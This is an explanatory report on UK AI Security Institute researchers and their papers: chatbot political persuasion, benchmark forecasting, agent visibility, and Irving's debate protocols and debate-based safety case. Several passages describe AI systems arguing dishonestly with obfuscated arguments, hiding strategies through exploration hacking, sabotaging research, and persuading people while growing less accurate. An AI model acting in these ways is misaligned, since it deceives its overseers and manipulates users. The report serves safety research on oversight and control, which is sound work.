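Hannah Rose Kirk is another Oxford researcher. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Hannah Rose Kirk*, she began a doctorate in social data science there in 2021, on how human feedback can shape language models, and had worked on online safety at the Alan Turing Institute. She also contributed to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

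#### How chatbots change political opinions

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what makes a chatbot persuasive. The study appeared in *Science* in December 2025, after a July preprint titled *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Five of its ten authors, including Black and Christopher Summerfield, gave AISI as an affiliation.

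Summerfield, whom AISI listed as its Research Director in June 2026, was one of two senior authors and also co-wrote the HiBayES paper. The byline doesn't show what Black contributed, but the team trained its own versions of several open models, which is similar to his work at EleutherAI.

More than 76,000 British adults took part in three experiments. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 models, and rated it again. The models argued for set positions on 707 issues. To measure persuasion, the researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

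The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinions by almost 12 points. In a separate comparison, talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the persuasive effect remained.

Model size mattered less than many people had feared. Ten times as much computing in a model's initial training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points, which suggests that the later stages of training matter more.

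The researchers then tried to make models more persuasive. They trained a second model to predict which reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot produced at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model that could run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, level with an older version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points on average.

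Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. An instruction to focus on facts and evidence worked better than storytelling or appeals to the participant's moral values. It produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of factual claims explains much of this. Across the instructions, each additional claim was associated with a gain of 0.3 points. This explanation is less certain than the comparison between instructions. The researchers assigned the instructions at random, but an instruction can change much more than the number of claims, and they compared only eight. The estimated correlation was 0.76, with a plausible range from 0.05 to 0.99.

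The team used language models and professional fact-checkers to assess 466,769 claims, and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* warns against concluding that false claims persuade better than true ones, since a model that has to produce many claims may run out of good ones.

The participants were paid, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Few people may choose to argue about politics with a chatbot for that long, so the effects outside an experiment could be much smaller. Changing a rating on a scale is also easier than changing what someone does. Hackenburg and Summerfield have since tested this with two colleagues in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, a paper cited in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026).

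## Authors who have left: Herbie Bradley and Geoffrey Irving

Herbie Bradley helped set up AISI and left in October 2024, before most of the papers described so far came out. Geoffrey Irving, its Chief Scientist, left in 2026 to start a research organisation, and several colleagues went with him.

### Herbie Bradley

Bradley is a doctoral student in engineering at Cambridge. In 2022 and 2023 he was a researcher at EleutherAI, where Sid Black also worked, and at a related group, CarperAI. He co-wrote the paper on Pythia, a family of open language models in eight sizes that researchers use to study how models change as they grow. At CarperAI he supervised the volunteers who built OpenELM, software that uses language models and evolutionary algorithms to produce varied training data.

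On his personal website, Bradley writes that he worked at the Frontier AI Taskforce and then AISI from summer 2023. He helped to build the team and organise the Bletchley summit, advised on policy and did research on evaluations. He left 14 months before AISI published its trends report, which may explain why he is not among the contributors.

Two of Bradley's papers came out while he was at the institute, and both give only Cambridge as his affiliation. One is *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), in which Chan, Ezell and colleagues considered how governments and others could find out where AI agents are in use and what they are doing. They discussed identifiers that show when an agent is involved in an interaction, real-time monitoring, and logs of an agent's activity. They argued that testing before release can't provide this information, because users may later retrain a model or connect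 it to new tools. They did not recommend adopting these measures immediately, partly because they could harm privacy and concentrate power.

#### Why benchmark scores are hard to predict

The other paper, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), is about forecasting. Developers can predict quite well how a model's average error in predicting text will fall as they use more computing power in training, but its score on a particular benchmark is much harder to predict. The paper looks for the point at which the predictability disappears in multiple-choice tests.

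For each question, the calculation starts with the probability that the model gives to the right answer, out of everything it could write next. The logarithm of this number usually improves steadily with computing. The evaluator then ignores everything except the listed options and works out the right answer's share of what remains:

share = P(right) / (P(right) + P(wrong₁) + P(wrong₂) + P(wrong₃))

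The model gets the question right if the right answer has a larger share than any other option.

Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and each of three wrong answers 1%. The right answer has 2/5, or 40%, of the four answers' total probability, and the model gets the question right. A larger model gives the right answer 6%, but it gives one wrong answer 9% and the other two 1% each. The probability of the right answer has tripled, but its share of the total has fallen to 6/17, or about 35%, and the larger model gets the question wrong. To forecast this result, someone would need to predict the 9% as well as the 6%.

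The researchers checked this on five families of open models, including Pythia, and twelve benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the logarithm of the right answer's probability had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. For the right answer's share, only 40% of the questions had a correlation that high. Marking each answer as right or wrong weakened the relationship further. The Brier score, a smoother measure that takes the model's confidence into account, did not restore the correlation lost in the earlier step.

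Averaging over many questions does not solve the problem either, because the shifts between wrong answers don't cancel out. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest also forecasting the probability of each wrong answer. These probabilities tended to rise with that of the right answer, but they varied by several orders of magnitude, so it is unclear whether the forecasts would be good enough. The models had at most 13 billion parameters. The explanation also doesn't directly apply to the agent tasks that AISI now uses, which have no fixed list of wrong answers.

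#### Policy work after AISI

Bradley has since written more about policy, including on his blog, AI Pathways. In *The Great Refactor*, he and Sastry proposed using AI to rewrite important open-source software in Rust, a programming language that prevents many errors in how programs use memory. The Institute for Progress, which published the essay, cites estimates that such errors cause around 70% of the vulnerabilities in software written in older languages such as C.

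Bradley also talks about AISI as an example of how to build expertise inside a government. The Entrepreneurs Network's *The Codemakers* is a notice of an interview with him that covered what the institute can teach about state capacity, a government's ability to get things done. In a 2026 article for CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, Marta Granados Hernández quotes him as attributing AISI's success to "political will early on, freedom to operate, funding, and attracting top talent". He helped to build AISI, so he is not a neutral judge. If he is right, a department that copied only AISI's recruitment methods would probably not match its success, because good researchers came partly for the freedom and the money to do the work.

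According to the same article, Bradley is founding an AI startup in San Francisco and doubts that any single outside evaluator could set global standards.

### Geoffrey Irving

Irving worked at Google Brain, then led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. He joined AISI as a Research Director in April 2024 and later became Chief Scientist.

In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving gave two main reasons for the move. He thought safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself, so governments needed to understand the unsolved problems in time to act on them. He also thought he would have more influence at AISI, because very few senior researchers were doing technical work close to policy. A more personal reason was that safety work inside a company can also speed up AI progress. He believed the benefits often outweighed that risk, but found the arguments "uneasy to live in day to day".

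In TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), he said that evaluations could not confidently rule out all risks and that some of the necessary experiments could probably happen only inside the companies. He acknowledged that AISI wanted to preserve its relationships with them, which he thought was hard to avoid while access was voluntary. This admission, from someone with reason to play the problem down, supports the worry about the Red Team's independence.

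#### How a debate could help a weaker judge

Irving's best-known idea at AISI was training AI systems through debate, which he and colleagues had proposed in 2018, before the institute existed. Developers often train a model by rewarding answers that people judge to be good, but this stops working when people can no longer tell which answers are good. In a debate, one AI system defends an answer and another attacks it, and a person only has to settle the small point they end up disagreeing on.

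Suppose one system writes a large change to a program and another claims that a function in it gives the wrong result. After a few exchanges, the dispute might come down to which version of a software library is installed. A person can check that quickly without reading the rest of the code.

Beth Barnes, whom Irving had hired at OpenAI, found a serious weakness when she had people debate physics problems. Irving explained in a 2026 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours that a dishonest debater could win with a long, plausible argument containing a flaw neither side could find. The honest debater could say only that something seemed wrong, which did not persuade the judge. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

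Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, tried to solve it by changing the rules:

1. One system, the prover, breaks its main claim into smaller claims.
2. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks a probability it thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The two repeat the process on that claim until they reach something simple enough for a person to judge.

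Under the old rules, a flaw that nobody could find helped the dishonest debater. Under the new ones, the estimator can give low probabilities to many parts of a suspicious argument, and the prover has to show that one of those probabilities is wrong. If neither side can find the flaw, the prover can't do that and loses. The researchers proved that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with a comparable amount of computing. The method would be of little use if the honest side always had to be far more powerful.

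However, the estimator can also defeat some correct arguments. Suppose a claim is true only if 100 independent steps are all correct. If each step has a 99.9% chance of being correct, the claim has about a 90% chance of being true. If each has a 99% chance, that falls to about 37%. The prover would struggle to demonstrate an estimator error of less than one percentage point on any single step, but errors that small across all the steps would change the result.

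The method therefore requires what the paper calls stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims must not greatly change the main one's. A programmer who supplies many overlapping tests can meet this condition more easily than one who relies on a long chain of reasoning. When no stable argument is available, the protocol rejects the claim even if it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, but the method won't be very useful if many important questions have no stable argument.

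The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of the authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and fixed the error. The corrected version, dated July 2026, lists Irving under his new organisation and notes that he did the work at AISI. The paper offers a new protocol, but Irving told 80,000 Hours that "we don't have a good solution" to obfuscated arguments, so the paper is best treated as a partial answer.

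#### From a debate to a safety case

AISI's Alignment Team also worked out what else would have to be true for debate to make an AI system safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) examines what would justify believing that an AI agent doing research inside an AI company won't sabotage that research. The Red Team's alignment sub-team, a separate group, tests models for such sabotage.

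In the imagined setting, one copy of the system answers developers' questions but cannot run code. Another does research in a data centre with no outside connection. It works for perhaps 12 hours, sends back something like a research paper, and then the developers reset the data centre. They train the system through debate and continue the training while it is in use. To argue that this is safe, the company would have to defend four claims:

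- Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible strategies.
- A system that plays this way makes mistakes, including dishonest ones, in no more than a small share of cases.
- Continued training keeps the error rate below a set limit during use.
- Errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

The claim about training is probably the hardest to defend. A model could avoid trying certain strategies so that training never rewards them, which is called exploration hacking. For example, it could withhold a good counterargument to keep people from learning about it. Buhl and colleagues list several ideas for detecting this, but say that nobody has a reliable method yet and that the sketch cannot currently support a strong safety argument.

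The claim that errors would be tolerable is also somewhat doubtful. Isolation and regular resets limit what the system can do directly, but the company still uses its results. A single false finding could matter a great deal if developers built their next model on it.

Experiments so far offer only limited support for debate. It has helped judges reach more accurate answers when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but not when debaters and judges had much the same information. A judge facing a superhuman system may lack ability as well as information.

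Besides doing its own research, the Alignment Team ran the Alignment Project, which funded AISI's 60 outside grants of February 2026. The team's former members put the fund at £30 million.

### The move to Resolution

Irving announced in May 2026 that he was leaving the institute. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he called the job his favourite to date and said he was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons. He planned to keep advising the institute.

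In June, he and six others launched a nonprofit research organisation called Sequent, which they later renamed Resolution. Two of the six, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, came from AISI's Alignment Team, and others from that team were to join later. The other four came from Timaeus, a group that uses a mathematical theory of learning to study how neural networks develop. The founders hope to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and to raise $100–150 million at first, comparable with AISI's annual budget of £66 million.

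The founders worry mainly that evidence from today's models may not hold for systems much more capable than people. They want theoretical reasons for confidence before anyone trains such a system, and they plan to have AI do much of the research. Irving thinks theory suits this approach because computers can check proofs. The founders say none of their lines of research is highly likely to succeed by itself, so they intend to pursue several at once.

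They considered joining an AI company, which would have given them better access to models, but decided against it for two reasons. If their research found only obstacles, they wanted to be free to say so loudly. They also believed that safety research in the companies had narrowed to a few approaches, mostly experimental, and that newcomers would find it hard not to follow. Irving had once thought that most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside the companies, a view he called "a bad take" in *Reflections on AISI*.

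The founders don't make a similar argument against working in government. Irving told 80,000 Hours that many safety researchers should leave the companies for governments, where one more person would make a bigger difference. His interviewer, Tom Reed, had also worked at AISI, on pre-deployment testing.

### AISI after Irving

Irving may be hard to replace. He has said that AISI finds it much easier to hire talented junior researchers than senior ones, and the founders of Resolution admit that they may worsen the general shortage of experienced researchers.

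UKTN's August 2026 report on AISI's new leaders did not mention a chief scientist, though AISI may have filled the post without much publicity. Jade Leung is also no longer Chief Technology Officer, so the institute lost the people in its two most senior technical posts within a few months.

The Alignment Team was still recruiting in October 2026, when it advertised for someone to lead work on risks from AI agents. This work is closer than debate theory to the systems people already use, but a single advert is weak evidence that the team has changed direction.
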